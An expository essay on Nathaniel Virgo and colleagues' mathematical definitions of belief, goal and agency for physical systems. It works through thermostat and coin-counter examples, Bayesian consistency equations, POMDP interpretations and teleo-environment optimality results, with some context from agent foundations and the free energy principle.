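# Nathaniel Virgo on when a physical system can be treated as an agent

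## The question Virgo asks and the ideas it starts from

Nathaniel Virgo is a researcher at the University of Hertfordshire and at the Earth-Life Science Institute (ELSI) in Tokyo. He works on mathematical definitions of belief, goal and agent that could apply to any physical system, whether an animal, a robot or a thermostat. He draws on artificial life (the study of lifelike behaviour in artificial systems), cognitive science, and category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures fit together.

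Nearly all of this work is joint. Simon McGregor of the University of Sussex began the programme on "as-if" agency that the later papers continue. Martin Biehl of Cross Labs in Japan had already tried to formalise agents in his doctoral thesis at Hertfordshire (Biehl 2017), using finite Markov chains, systems whose next state depends at random on the present one. Manuel Baltieri of the company Araya, the independent researcher Matteo Capucci, and timorl, who signs with that name alone, each co-wrote one or more of the papers.

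From November 2021 to July 2024, Virgo and Biehl led a project called *Bayesian Agents in a Physical World*, funded by the John Templeton Foundation. ELSI's *Project* page lists Virgo as a Specially Appointed Associate Professor. In their summary on the foundation's page for the project, Virgo and Biehl write that an observer has some choice about what to treat as an agent, but the choice is limited because only some systems can be consistently interpreted as agents.

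Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) open *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, the first paper in the series, by asking when it makes sense to say that a physical system is learning about its environment or trying to achieve something, "rather than merely being dynamically coupled to its environment". A room thermostat illustrates the difficulty. Suppose its sensor sends the signal "cold" below 21 °C and "warm" otherwise, and the heater runs after "cold" and stops after "warm". People readily say that the thermostat thinks the room is cold and wants it warmer, although an electrician can explain everything the switch does without using the words "thinks" or "wants".

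### Whether a thermostat is an agent

Researchers have disagreed for decades about which systems count as agents. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* and a 1994 survey by Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings include even simple feedback devices. The philosophers Hans Jonas (in 1953) and Fred Dretske (in 1999) held that a thermostat may behave in some ways as if it were an agent, but isn't one. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) describe this history in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* and see similarities in current disputes over whether large language models are agents.

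*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) defends the sceptical side. It argues that behaviour alone cannot show whether a system is an agent, because outside obstacles may stop a system from doing what it otherwise could, and because very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. On this view, a thermostat "merely reacts" because it has no internal process for weighing alternatives. The argument is weaker than it looks. Its evidence about mechanisms comes from artificial agents that seek out as many different paths as possible and perform as well as reward-maximisers. But these agents behave far more variably than reward-maximisers, so only their performance is the same. The claim about the thermostat rests on what most people would intuitively say.

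An experiment would be a better guide to agency than intuition. In *Math for AI Safety*, the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) proposes wiring the thermostat's output to an air conditioner. When the temperature drops, the thermostat then turns on the air conditioner, which lowers the temperature further. The thermostat steers the room toward its set temperature only while the mechanisms around it stay fixed. A system that kept succeeding after such rewirings would need some model of what each mechanism does. People also fail after some rewirings, so the test is better suited to measuring degrees of agency than to deciding whether something is an agent. Levine does hold that agency comes in degrees.

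### The intentional stance and as-if agency

The philosopher Daniel Dennett approached the problem by describing three ways an observer can predict what a thing will do. Jan Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* applies this scheme to groups. In the physical stance, the observer applies the laws of physics. In the design stance, the observer assumes that the thing works as its maker intended. In the intentional stance, the observer treats it as a rational agent, attributes beliefs and desires to it, and predicts that it will act sensibly given them. Someone playing against a chess program could not use its circuit diagram to predict its moves, but can predict them fairly well by assuming that it wants to win and can see the threat to its queen. Dennett held that any system this strategy predicts reliably is a believer in the full sense, and that no further inner fact is required.

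In papers of 2016 and 2017, McGregor turned the stance into a research programme that compares what a system physically does with what a theory of ideal rationality prescribes. In the 2017 definition, which McGregor and colleagues quote, X is an as-if agent if its effects on its environment are "roughly rational decisions under some formal theory of rationality". The definition has two parameters, R and C. R is the theory of rationality, and C is the beliefs, preferences and other cognitive parameters that the theory needs as inputs. The thermostat is therefore an as-if agent only with respect to a particular R and C.

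Let R be the theory that an agent maximises expected utility. An observer might fill in C by saying that the thermostat believes the heater warms the room, believes the room cools when the heater is off, and prefers temperatures near 21 °C. Its switching is then rational. But a second observer could say that the thermostat believes its switch cools the room, believes the room warms when the switch is off, and wants the temperature to be as far from 21 °C as possible. On the signal "cold" it switches on to make the room colder, and on "warm" it switches off to make it hotter. The behaviour is the same under both readings, and equally rational. Under the second reading, the thermostat is badly mistaken about its surroundings when it controls a heater, but gets what it wants when it controls Levine's air conditioner.

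The as-if papers speak of interpretations in the plural because of examples like this. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), the mathematical companion to the paper by McGregor, timorl and Virgo, treats the stance as optional and says that a given system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways. It contrasts this with earlier work that tries to tell agents from non-agents by experiment, an approach that assumes someone has already defined the two classes.

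The programme is deliberately neutral on whether a "true" agent must meet some further condition. Jonas and Dretske may be right that thermostats lack something important, but McGregor and colleagues think it would still be worth having a theory of the sense in which even a thermostat behaves as if it were an agent.

Although the observer chooses the beliefs, the theory can still be wrong, because once the observer has fixed R and C, whether the behaviour matches is a matter of fact. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) write that the goals and beliefs "belong to the observer as much as to the agent itself", but that the patterns in the dynamics that make an interpretation possible are a real property of the system. It is harder to say how much these patterns limit the observer's choice of goals and beliefs, and much of the later mathematics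 bears on this question.

### Why agent foundations wants such definitions

Agent foundations is research into what agents, beliefs and goals are in general, done mostly by people concerned with AI alignment. Dovetail, a group in the field, wants to use foundational mathematics about the nature of AI agents to help humanity get through the creation of powerful AI. *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science* quotes that mission with approval and adds that people in the field do not seem to have settled what the field is.

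One of its founding texts, Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019), explains why textbook definitions are inadequate. The usual models of rational action put the agent outside its environment, acting on it as a player acts on a video game. A real agent is part of the world it reasons about. It is made of parts that something could modify, and its models have to fit inside the environment they describe. Its beliefs must therefore be realised in the states of some piece of matter, and Virgo's question starts from this requirement.

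One reason to define agents is AI safety. Levine's September 2026 survey, which invites mathematicians into the field, includes a section titled "What is an agent?" that uses a drone as an example. Depending on its goal, the drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb, and even with a friendly goal, it may set the pizza down on a highway if its map is wrong. Safety therefore depends on both goals and beliefs, which engineers would like to measure but can't until someone defines them. Levine grants that the old reply, that only the operator has goals, is correct for calculators and compilers, but he finds Dennett's stance increasingly useful for AI agents. According to *Defining agents*, a page on the field's research problems, a formal test for agents would probably also have a more practical use, showing where in an AI system its world-model and values lie.

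That hope depends on there being something inside to find. The agent-like structure problem is whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like internal structure. *Agent structure problem* traces the question within the field to a short post by Scott Garrabrant in 2019. It became popular when John Wentworth stated a version in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) and offered a bounty for progress. In Wentworth's version, the conjecture is that a system that steers far-away parts of the world into a small portion of their possible states very probably contains a world-model and a search process.

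The comments on Wentworth's post contain good arguments for and against the conjecture. Thane Ruthenis reasoned that to control a distant point, a system has to predict everything else that acts on that point and offset it in advance, and that whatever does the predicting deserves to be called a world-model. He had in mind a thermostat that could hold its temperature against a hostile civilisation trying to cool the room, not an ordinary one. Alex Flint replied with an algorithm that samples many candidate world-models, adjusts its plan slightly in light of each one, gives more weight to the models that fit the data, and repeats. In the long run it should reach the same plan as an agent that first models and then plans, though with more computation, and no model in its memory represents its overall beliefs.

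Flint's case seems to me-free of any trick about behaviour: it puts the pressure on the word "contains".

Whether Flint's algorithm "contains" a model depends on what "contains" means. If a model has to be a separate component, the algorithm has none. Virgo's approach doesn't require an observer to find a separate model, because it allows the observer to attribute beliefs to the states of the whole system.

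In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Alex Altair (2024) tried to state the question mathematically. He proposes running every possible policy (a rule for acting on observations) for t steps in a wide class of environments and keeping those that perform well enough. Some of these policies may be look-up tables, which list an action for every possible sequence of observations and have little or no structure. With two possible observations per step, a table for 20 steps needs more than a million rows, so a limit on the length of the policy's description removes such tables. Altair would then like to prove that each remaining policy π satisfies struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε, where struct measures agent structure from 0 to 1 and ε shrinks towards zero as t grows and performance nears the ideal. He says this is not yet a conjecture, because struct and most of the other terms are undefined.

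Part of the conclusion follows from a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which Levine recounts. Suppose an agent responds almost optimally to each of a large family of local changes to its environment, and an experimenter tells it which change applies. For almost all decision problems of the kind Richens and Everitt study, an outsider who knows the agent's utility can then infer an approximate causal model of the relevant environment from the agent's choices alone. The theorem doesn't show whether the agent represents that model internally, which is the part that matters for the structure problem.

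Virgo's documented connection to AI safety is the support that the intentional stance work received. PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems), an organisation that brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety, supported it financially and technically. The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group at Charles University in Prague supported McGregor's part with a scholarship grant, and a Templeton grant paid for Virgo's. No talk, interview or post in which Virgo discusses AI risk or alignment has been found. In their project summary, he and Biehl say only that the work should help to "build better artificial agents".

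### Kernels, machines and one step of filtering

McGregor's 2017 definition depends only on what a system does. The 2021 paper also considers the system's internal state. It uses an interpretation map, which is a function from the system's physical states to the beliefs an observer attributes to it. Stating when such a map is acceptable requires a few mathematical tools, all of which have simple finite versions.

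A Markov kernel is a function that assigns to each input a probability distribution over outputs. For example, a noisy temperature sensor might read "cold" with probability 0.9 and "warm" with probability 0.1 if the room is chilly, and with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8 if the room is mild. This resembles conditional probability, but Virgo and colleagues point out that a kernel gives a distribution for every input even if nobody has said how likely the inputs are. The sensor's kernel gives the probabilities of its readings in a chilly room even if the room is never chilly.

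A machine consists of a set of states, a set of inputs, and a kernel that gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and input. For example, after a cold reading, a thermostat with a sticky relay might switch from "off" to "on" with probability 0.95 and stay "off" with probability 0.05. In a deterministic machine, all the probabilities are 0 or 1.

A Moore machine also has an output, which depends only on its current state. Virgo and colleagues (2025) use deterministic Moore machines for their agents, with the convention that the machine acts first, then receives a sensor value and changes state. Here is a cautious thermostat that waits for two cold readings in a row:

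| State | Output | Next state after "cold" | Next state after "warm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| idle | heater off | alert | idle |
| alert | heater off | heating | idle |
| heating | heater on | heating | idle |

The thermostat does the same thing in its "idle" and "alert" states, which differ only in how it will respond later. We might describe the alert thermostat as suspecting that the room is chilly.

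The observer can make "suspects" precise by using Bayes' rule as the standard for how suspicion ought to change. Under this rule, the new probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its old probability times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. If the chance that the room is chilly starts at 0.5 and the sensor reads "cold", the two products are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for chilly and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for mild. Dividing the product for chilly by the sum of the two gives the new probability that the room is chilly, 0.45 / 0.55, or about 0.82.

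That calculation assumes the room's state is fixed. Bayesian filtering handles a hidden state that changes, and each step consists of prediction and conditioning. Suppose that with the heater off, a chilly room stays chilly with probability 0.8 and a mild room turns chilly with probability 0.4. Starting again from 0.5, the predicted probability of a chilly room is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. If the reading is then "cold", conditioning gives the products 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, and the belief that the room is chilly rises to 0.54 / 0.62, about 0.87. A second cold reading, with the heater still off, raises it to about 0.93. If the first reading is "warm" instead, the products are 0.06 and 0.32, and the belief falls to about 0.16.

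An observer might now label the thermostat's idle state 0.5, its alert state 0.87 and its heating state 0.93. Two cold readings in a row fit these labels well, but a warm reading does not, because an idle thermostat stays idle, so its label stays at 0.5 when the belief should have dropped to 0.16.

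## 2021: when a system's states can be read as beliefs

The labels 0.5, 0.87 and 0.93 failed on the cautious thermostat, but other labels might work, or the same labels might work with a different account of the room. The 2021 paper replaces this trial and error with a definition. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) liken the 2021 paper's approach to earlier work on interpreting physical systems as performing computations.

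### The consistency equation

The definition starts with a machine. Write γ(y′ | y, s) for the probability that the machine moves to state y′ when it is in state y and receives input s. The observer then adds an interpretation map ψ and a model κ:

- ψ(h | y) is the probability that the observer has the machine assign to the hidden state h when the machine is in state y.
- κ(h′, s | h) is the probability, according to the model, that a world in hidden state h moves to h′ and sends the machine the input s.

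Together, these determine what the machine in state y should expect next. The probability it gives to the hidden state h′ and the input s occurring together is

joint(h′, s | y) = Σₕ ψ(h | y) κ(h′, s | h).

Adding this up over all h′ gives the probability of the input alone, pred(s | y).

Virgo and colleagues state the consistency equation as the equality of two procedures. In one, the observer draws a hidden state and an input from the joint distribution and feeds the input to the machine. In the other, the observer draws only an input, feeds it to the machine, and then draws a hidden state from the belief attached to the machine's new state. The interpretation is consistent if both procedures give the same probabilities for every combination of input, hidden state and new machine state. When all the sets are finite, this means that whenever γ(y′ | y, s) is greater than zero,

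joint(h′, s | y) = pred(s | y) × ψ(h′ | y′).

Dividing both sides by pred(s | y) gives Bayes' rule, so the belief attached to the new state must be the old belief, moved forward one step and conditioned on the input. The paper uses the term "reasoner" for a machine together with one consistent interpretation.

The equation shows that no labels would have worked for the cautious thermostat with the noisy sensor. A warm reading sends all three states to "idle". Under this model, the higher the probability of a chilly room before a warm reading, the higher it is afterwards, so different beliefs can't become the same belief. The three states therefore need the same label. But then a cold reading would have to leave the thermostat with the same belief as a warm one, which is impossible if the readings carry any information.

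A model with a perfect sensor does work. Suppose the room changes as before, so that a mild room turns chilly with probability 0.4, but the sensor reads "cold" exactly when the room is chilly. The observer labels "idle" as certainty that the room is mild, and both "alert" and "heating" as certainty that it is chilly. From "idle", the joint probability of a chilly room and a cold reading is 0.4, the predicted probability of a cold reading is also 0.4, and the new label gives a chilly room probability 1, so the equation holds. It also holds for the other five transitions. "Alert" and "heating" carry the same belief, which the definition permits because an interpretation map can assign one belief to physically different states.

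The equation covers only a single step, but Virgo and colleagues prove that if a deterministic machine satisfies it, the machine's beliefs stay correct over any finite series of inputs. The belief attached to its final state gives the probability of the current hidden state, given the starting belief and the whole series. They expect the same to hold for random machines but do not prove it.

The equation does not constrain what happens after an input to which the reasoner gave probability zero, because both sides are then zero. Virgo and colleagues call such an input subjectively impossible. In one of their examples, a three-state machine starts undecided between two hypotheses and becomes certain of one after a single input. If it then receives the input it had ruled out, it may go to any state, even at random. They liken this to the rule in logic that anything follows from a contradiction,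 and suggest that a different definition could leave the belief undefined in such cases or require it to be sensible.

### Which transitions are possible

In the finite version of the equation, γ appears only in the condition that it be greater than zero, so the size of a nonzero probability makes no difference. For example, if the thermostat's sticky relay failed to switch on half the time instead of one time in twenty, the thermostat would admit the same interpretations.

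The same example shows how randomness restricts which beliefs an observer can attribute. Bayes' rule gives only one correct belief for a thermostat that was off and then received a cold reading. Since the thermostat may turn on or stay off, the observer has to attribute that belief to both states, unless the observer says the thermostat had ruled out a cold reading.

Suppose that every state of a finite machine can follow every state, including itself, under every input. When the machine receives an input that the reasoner in its current state thinks possible, only one belief is correct afterwards. The machine could then be in any of its states, so they must all be assigned that same belief. The machine therefore has only trivial interpretations, in which the belief never changes. A trivial interpretation always exists, for example one whose model has a single hidden state.

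Virgo and colleagues call this "a fairly strong constraint" on a machine's dynamics. It seems to me a harsh one for real physical systems.

Thermal noise could give a thermostat's relay a one-in-a-trillion chance of jumping to any position. Nobody watching the thermostat would notice, but this chance alone would rule out every interpretation in which the thermostat's beliefs change. Before applying the definition, an observer has to idealise the system by treating its rarest transitions as impossible.

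### Fixed hidden states and the coin counter

The equation becomes simpler if the hidden state never changes. The model then reduces to a kernel φ(s | h), the probability of each input given a fixed hypothesis h, and the reasoner treats its inputs as independent samples from one unknown source. For every possible transition from y to y′ on input s, the condition is

ψ(h | y) φ(s | h) = pred(s | y) ψ(h | y′).

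For deterministic machines, Virgo and colleagues show that their condition is exactly the definition of a conjugate prior that Bart Jacobs had given in category theory. A conjugate prior is a family of probability distributions in which a Bayesian update of any member gives a member of the same family, so a computer can store a few numbers identifying the current distribution and change only those numbers when data arrive. Here the machine's states are the stored numbers, and the interpretation map ψ gives the distribution that each set of numbers stands for. Jacobs began with a statistical model and looked for a convenient way to update it, whereas Virgo and colleagues begin with the machine and ask which models fit it.

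The Kalman filter, which engineers use to track moving objects, does the same for a hidden state that changes. Virgo describes it this way in *Unifilar Machines and the Adjoint Structure of Bayesian Filtering* (2023). The filter's states stand for Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. If the filter predicts a position of 10 with variance 4, and a sensor whose errors also have variance 4 reads 14, the filter's new state is 12 and 2, the mean and variance of the correct new distribution.

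A simpler machine shows how much freedom an observer has. It receives the results of coin tosses and stores only d, the number of heads minus the number of tails. Suppose an observer reads the machine as inferring which of two coins is being tossed, one that lands heads with probability 0.8 and one with probability 0.2, and attributes even odds to it at d = 0. A head is four times as likely from the first coin, so each head multiplies the odds in that coin's favour by 4 and each tail divides them by 4, which makes the odds 4 to the power d.

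At d = 2 the odds are 16 to 1, a probability of 16/17. If another head comes up, Bayes' rule gives (16 × 0.8) / (16 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2) = 12.8/13 = 64/65. That head also moves the machine to d = 3, where the label is 64/65 as well.

Another observer can read the same machine as deciding between coins with heads probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. In this reading, each head multiplies the odds in favor of the 0.9 coin by 9.

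| d | Belief in the 0.8 coin, against 0.2 | Belief in the 0.9 coin, against 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1/5 | 1/10 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 4/5 | 9/10 |
| 2 | 16/17 | 81/82 |
| 3 | 64/65 | 729/730 |

Both columns satisfy the consistency equation at every step, and no measurement of the machine could favour one over the other. These numbers are illustrative. An appendix to the 2021 paper uses the same machine with coins of 0.75 and 0.25, for which Bayes' rule gives odds of 3 to the power d. (The formula printed there gives two probabilities that add up to 1/2 and favour the wrong coin, apparently by a slip.)

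Some readings don't fit the machine. With coins of 0.8 and 0.3, a head multiplies the odds by 8/3 and a tail multiplies them by 2/7, so a head followed by a tail should multiply them by 16/21. But the machine returns to the same d, with the same label, so the odds haven't changed. A reading with two different coins, both with nonzero probability, works only if their heads probabilities add up to 1.

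A machine that stores both counts can be read in more ways. Using the beta distribution, the standard conjugate prior for coin tosses, an observer can read it as estimating a bias that could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Virgo and colleagues show that it also inherits the simpler machine's two-coin readings, because the two counts determine their difference. Suppose both counts start at 1, which under the beta reading means that the machine initially considers every bias equally likely, and they reach 102 heads and 100 tails. The beta reading then gives heads on the next toss a probability of 102/202, or about 0.505. The reading with two coins that land heads with probability 0.8 and 0.2 gives it a probability of 13/17, or about 0.76.

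An experimenter could in principle check whether an interpretation is consistent by measuring the machine's transitions, but could not use those measurements to choose among the consistent interpretations. The 2021 paper leaves open whether a wider context, such as what a designer intended or what evolution selected for, could settle the choice. In 2025, Virgo and colleagues took the firmer position that if it makes sense at all to ask which interpretation is correct, the question is about something outside the system.

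### Consistent but false beliefs

The definition doesn't refer to the machine's real surroundings. The model κ is part of the interpretation, and the world it describes need not exist, so a reasoner can be consistent and still be wrong about its surroundings.

Suppose someone feeds the difference counter the results of a fair coin. After 100 tosses, d will on average be about 8 away from zero. Under the reading with coins of 0.8 and 0.2, the machine's odds at d = 8 are 65,536 to 1 in favour of one of those coins, though the coin being tossed is neither. Every update was still correct, because Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among the hypotheses in the model, and a fair coin was not one of them.

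The false belief can also concern how events are connected. If heads and tails alternate, the counter moves between 0 and 1 and the attributed belief moves between 1/2 and 4/5. Under this reading, the machine treats the tosses as independent, so it never learns the pattern.

Virgo and colleagues deliberately allow for false beliefs. A system that reasons correctly in one environment may end up in another where the same inferences fail, and they want to be able to say that it still has beliefs there. Consistency is therefore no evidence that a system knows anything about its actual surroundings. An observer who wants to claim that it does must also compare its model with the world.

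### The free energy principle

The free energy principle, a theory of self-organising systems developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, was already centred on the idea that a system's internal states stand for probability distributions over the outside world. Its proponents arrive at this idea from physics. In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020), Friston, Lancelot Da Costa and Thomas Parr hold that anything that reaches a nonequilibrium steady state can be construed as performing an elementary kind of Bayesian inference. In such a state, the probabilities of a system's configurations stay constant although the system is not at thermal equilibrium.

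Da Costa, Friston and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian mechanics for stationary processes*, give a precise version. They divide the world into internal states, external states and a boundary between them called a Markov blanket. Once the state of the blanket is known, the internal state gives no further information about the external one. They then assume that the whole system has a Gaussian steady state. Each blanket state has an average internal state and an average external state, and under a further condition, a function called the synchronisation map takes the internal average to the external one. The belief encoded by an internal state is a Gaussian distribution centred on the external value the map assigns to it.

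In one of their examples, which has one external, one blanket and one internal quantity, their formulas imply that an internal value of 1 encodes the belief that the external quantity is around 1, with variance 1/2. Reversing the sign of the link between the external quantity and the blanket leaves the joint statistics of the blanket and the internal state unchanged, but an internal value of 1 then encodes the belief that the external quantity is around −1. Under the 2021 definition of Virgo and colleagues, a change outside the machine could never change which beliefs an observer may attribute to it.

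Friston ties beliefs to the true environment because, in *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), he ascribes beliefs to internal states in the sense that they are about external states. By that standard, the difference counter's belief in a nonexistent coin is hardly about anything. Virgo and colleagues grant that the model closest to the true environment may be the best one. But Biehl and Virgo, in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), point out that a model derived from the actual environment cannot differ from it. In the theory of Da Costa and colleagues, random fluctuations can still make a particular belief inaccurate, but the model behind the belief is always the true one. The 2021 paper keeps the model separate from the true environment, so an observer can still choose the true environment as the model but can also describe systematic error.

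The proponents have changed their position on a separate issue, the assumption of a steady state. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) concedes that the assumption makes the principle less general, though how much less is still under debate. In *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) drop the assumption and work with the probabilities of whole paths through time. Their version still obtains beliefs from the joint behaviour of the system and its real surroundings, so the disagreement over false models remains.

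The exact relation between the two theories is unknown. In an appendix, Virgo and colleagues match their parts: internal states correspond to machine states, sensory states to inputs, and the Gaussian belief to an interpretation map. They could not find a consistency equation that the Gaussian belief obeys. Such an equation would have to allow for continuous time and approximate inference, and their definition covers neither. Four years later, Virgo and colleagues still write that they do not know whether their results relate to the principle in a precise way.

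### Exact updating, without actions or goals

The restriction to exact inference excludes even very close approximations. The difference counter needs unlimited memory because d can grow without limit. Suppose an engineer builds one that stops counting at 10. If it receives another head at 10, it stays there, although the odds should rise from 4 to the power 10 to 4 to the power 11. The two probabilities differ by less than one in a million, but the reading with coins of 0.8 and 0.2 is now inconsistent. Virgo and colleagues expect that similar equations exist for approximate filtering, and even for theories of rational belief that aren't Bayesian. Without such an equation, the definition doesn't distinguish this counter from a machine that updates at random.

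A reasoner also has no goals and takes no actions. Biehl and Virgo say that it is not an agent, and their paper adds the missing goals and actions. The 2021 definition does not refer to a machine's output, so an engineer could disconnect the thermostat from its heater without changing the beliefs that an observer may attribute to it.

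## 2022 to early 2025: adding goals and actions

To include the thermostat's heater, Biehl and Virgo use a standard problem from control theory, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a POMDP, a decision-maker chooses actions for reward without seeing the state of the world. The problem consists of hidden states, actions, sensor values, a reward r(h, a) for taking action a in hidden state h, and a kernel κ(h′, s | h, a), the probability that the world then moves to h′ and produces the sensor value s. The aim is to maximise the expected sum of all rewards, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ below 1.

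The decision-maker therefore acts on a belief b about the hidden state. The best total it can expect from b, written V\*(b), satisfies the Bellman equation:

V\*(b) = maxₐ [ Σₕ b(h) r(h, a) + γ Σₛ Pr(s | b, a) V\*(b′) ].

Here b′ is the Bayesian update of b after action a and sensor value s. The optimal policy π\* assigns to each belief an action that achieves this maximum.

Now take a Moore machine whose output in state m is ω(m). An observer may interpret it as solving a given POMDP if some interpretation map ψ meets two conditions:

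- The attributed beliefs satisfy the consistency equation, with the machine's output now counted among the things that affect the hidden state.
- In every state, ω(m) = π\*(ψ(m)), so the machine does what is optimal given the belief attributed to it.

Biehl and Virgo propose to call the machine and the POMDP together an agent. The machine never receives the rewards, and neither the rewards nor the hidden states need to exist physically. Biehl and Virgo check the intentional stance against the machine's dynamics, whereas Dennett judges it by its predictions. They assume the observer already knows these dynamics, which they call "admittedly a strong assumption".

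The second condition rules out the earlier reading of the cautious thermostat, in which the sensor is perfect. That reading attributed the same belief to "alert" and "heating", but the heater is off in one and on in the other, and π\* allows only one action per belief. A richer model avoids this problem by using three hidden states, "mild", "newly chilly" and "still chilly", which correspond to "idle", "alert" and "heating" respectively. In this model, the heater has no effect on the room. The reward is 1 for running the heater when the room is still chilly or leaving it off otherwise, and 0 for anything else. The thermostat now solves the POMDP, but only because the observer chose to reward what it already does.

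The paper's own, less contrived example uses a problem with two hidden states, two actions and a known optimal policy, which E. J. Sondik published in 1978. The machine's state is a number m between 0 and 1, which the observer interprets as the probability of hidden state 1. The machine outputs action 1 when m is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. If m starts at 0.5, the machine outputs action 2. A sensor value of 2 then lowers m to 0.12, just above the threshold, so the machine repeats action 2. A second sensor value of 2 lowers m to about 0.105, and the machine switches to action 1.

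The paper's table of rewards seems to list costs. In hidden state 1 it gives 4 for action 1 and 0 for action 2, yet the machine chooses action 2 when it is certain of that state. The figures fit this choice if they are costs, which were the subject of Sondik's article. A policy that minimized only the next step's cost would then switch to action 1 at m = 0.2. The optimal policy switches only at greater certainty, partly because action 2 makes the lower-cost state more likely at the next step.

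### A universal machine of behaviours

These definitions start from a machine's internal states, but an observer who can't open the system sees only inputs and outputs. Virgo's *Unifilar Machines and the Adjoint Structure of Bayesian Filtering* helps to connect the two views. A unifilar machine's output is random, but its current state, input and output together determine its next state. Virgo turns any model with hidden states into a unifilar machine whose states are beliefs about those hidden states. He proves that the structure-preserving maps from another unifilar machine into this one correspond exactly to interpretation maps that satisfy a version of the consistency equation. This correspondence is called an adjunction. He also shows that the transducers, which describe input-output behaviour without internal states, together form the state space of one universal machine. Each state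 of any unifilar machine with the same inputs and outputs matches exactly one transducer, which describes that machine's behaviour from then on. The proof covers probability distributions with finitely many possible outcomes. In general probability theory, a universal machine may not exist if the input can be any real number.

### Attributing goals from behaviour alone

The two *Formalising the intentional stance* papers of January 2025 work only with transducers. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* defines a transducer as a probability distribution over the next output together with, for each input and each possible output, another transducer for the steps that follow. Coinduction, the counterpart of mathematical induction for objects that never end, makes this circular-looking definition rigorous. The cautious thermostat's "idle" and "alert" states give different transducers, because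 a single cold reading leads to heating from only one of them. A microchip that imitated the thermostat perfectly would have the same transducer.

The observer knows the system's transducer, called its policy, and so knows how the system would respond to any series of inputs. To attribute beliefs and a goal, the observer couples the policy to a teleo-environment, another transducer that takes in the system's actions and returns sensor values. The teleo-environment also returns a signal, ⊤ for success or ⊥ for no success, which the system doesn't receive. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher probability of producing at least one success.

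If a system's policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, the observer may attribute that teleo-environment to the system as its beliefs and goal together. As in the earlier papers, this attribution does not depend on the system's real surroundings.

This differs from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Such methods usually assume the environment is known, whereas a teleo-environment combines the environment and the goal, so the observer has to attribute both at once. McGregor and colleagues expect that computing these attributions would take too much computation to be practical. They prove general facts about attributions rather than trying to compute them.

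### Value-laden filtering

McGregor and colleagues use an example to show that counting only the first success has an odd effect on beliefs. On the first step, the agent has a 0.9 probability of succeeding and entering environment X. Otherwise it enters environment Y without succeeding. From then on, action A brings success in X and action B brings success in Y, but the agent can't tell which environment it is in.

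An agent that always chooses A succeeds at least once with probability 0.9, since A achieves nothing in Y. An agent that always chooses B succeeds with probability 1, because it has either succeeded already or is in Y, where B works. The optimal agent therefore acts as if it were certainly in Y, although X is nine times as likely.

Ordinary Bayesian filtering leaves the probability of X at 0.9, and an agent that used this belief to maximise its chance of success from now on would wrongly choose A. The agent chooses correctly if its update also conditions on the signal ⊥. Of the two possible first steps, only the one that leads to Y comes with ⊥, so the updated probability of Y is 1. McGregor and colleagues call this value-laden filtering. It conditions on no success so far, even though the agent never sees the signal and may already have succeeded.

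Their theorem covers every teleo-environment ε. If a policy π is optimal for ε, then after any sequence of actions and sensor values that can occur without success, the rest of π is optimal for ε updated on that sequence and a ⊥ at every step.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after one such step, some other policy would do better in the updated environment. A new policy could then copy π except after that step, when it would switch to the better one. The step has a positive probability of occurring without success, so the new policy would have a higher overall chance of success than π, contradicting π's optimality. Repeating the argument covers histories of any length.

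The 2021 paper made consistent updating a condition on interpretations. Here a form of it follows from optimality, so an observer who starts with a permissible attribution can always keep it up to date. The updated attribution is usually one of many permissible ones.

The observer can also avoid the strange belief by changing the goal. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* defines single-success truncation, which removes every success after the first from a teleo-environment without changing any policy's chance of at least one success. After truncation, A no longer brings success in X in the example. Ordinary filtering then gives X a probability of 0.9, and the agent still chooses B, because nothing it does in X matters. An observer may therefore describe the same agent as certain that it is in Y, or as fairly sure that it is in X and has already succeeded.

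### Why optimality is not a test for agents

Every policy is optimal for some teleo-environment, because all policies do equally well in one where success never occurs. A stricter condition is that the policy be uniquely optimal, so that an observer who knows the teleo-environment could predict exactly how the system will behave. McGregor and colleagues prove that a policy is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment if and only if it is deterministic.

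One half of the proof shows that a random policy can't be uniquely optimal. Suppose a policy at some point chooses between two actions with equal probability. It is an even mixture of two other policies, one that takes the first action with probability 0.6 at that point and one that takes it with probability 0.4. The mixture's chance of success is the average of theirs, so at least one of them does at least as well as the original.

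For the other half, we start with any deterministic policy and build an environment to test it. The environment sends random sensor values and gives success with probability 3/4 at each step. If the system departs from the policy, success becomes impossible from the next step on. A system that follows the policy fails through the first n steps with probability (1/4)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so it is certain to succeed eventually. Any other policy has some chance of departing from this one before its first success, and so of never succeeding.

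For the cautious thermostat, starting in "idle", the test sends "cold" and "warm" with equal probability. A rival might differ only in leaving the heater off at its third action if the first two readings were both cold. It fails if those readings occur (probability 1/4) and the first three steps bring no success (probability 1/64). Its chance of success is 255/256, compared with 1 for the original.

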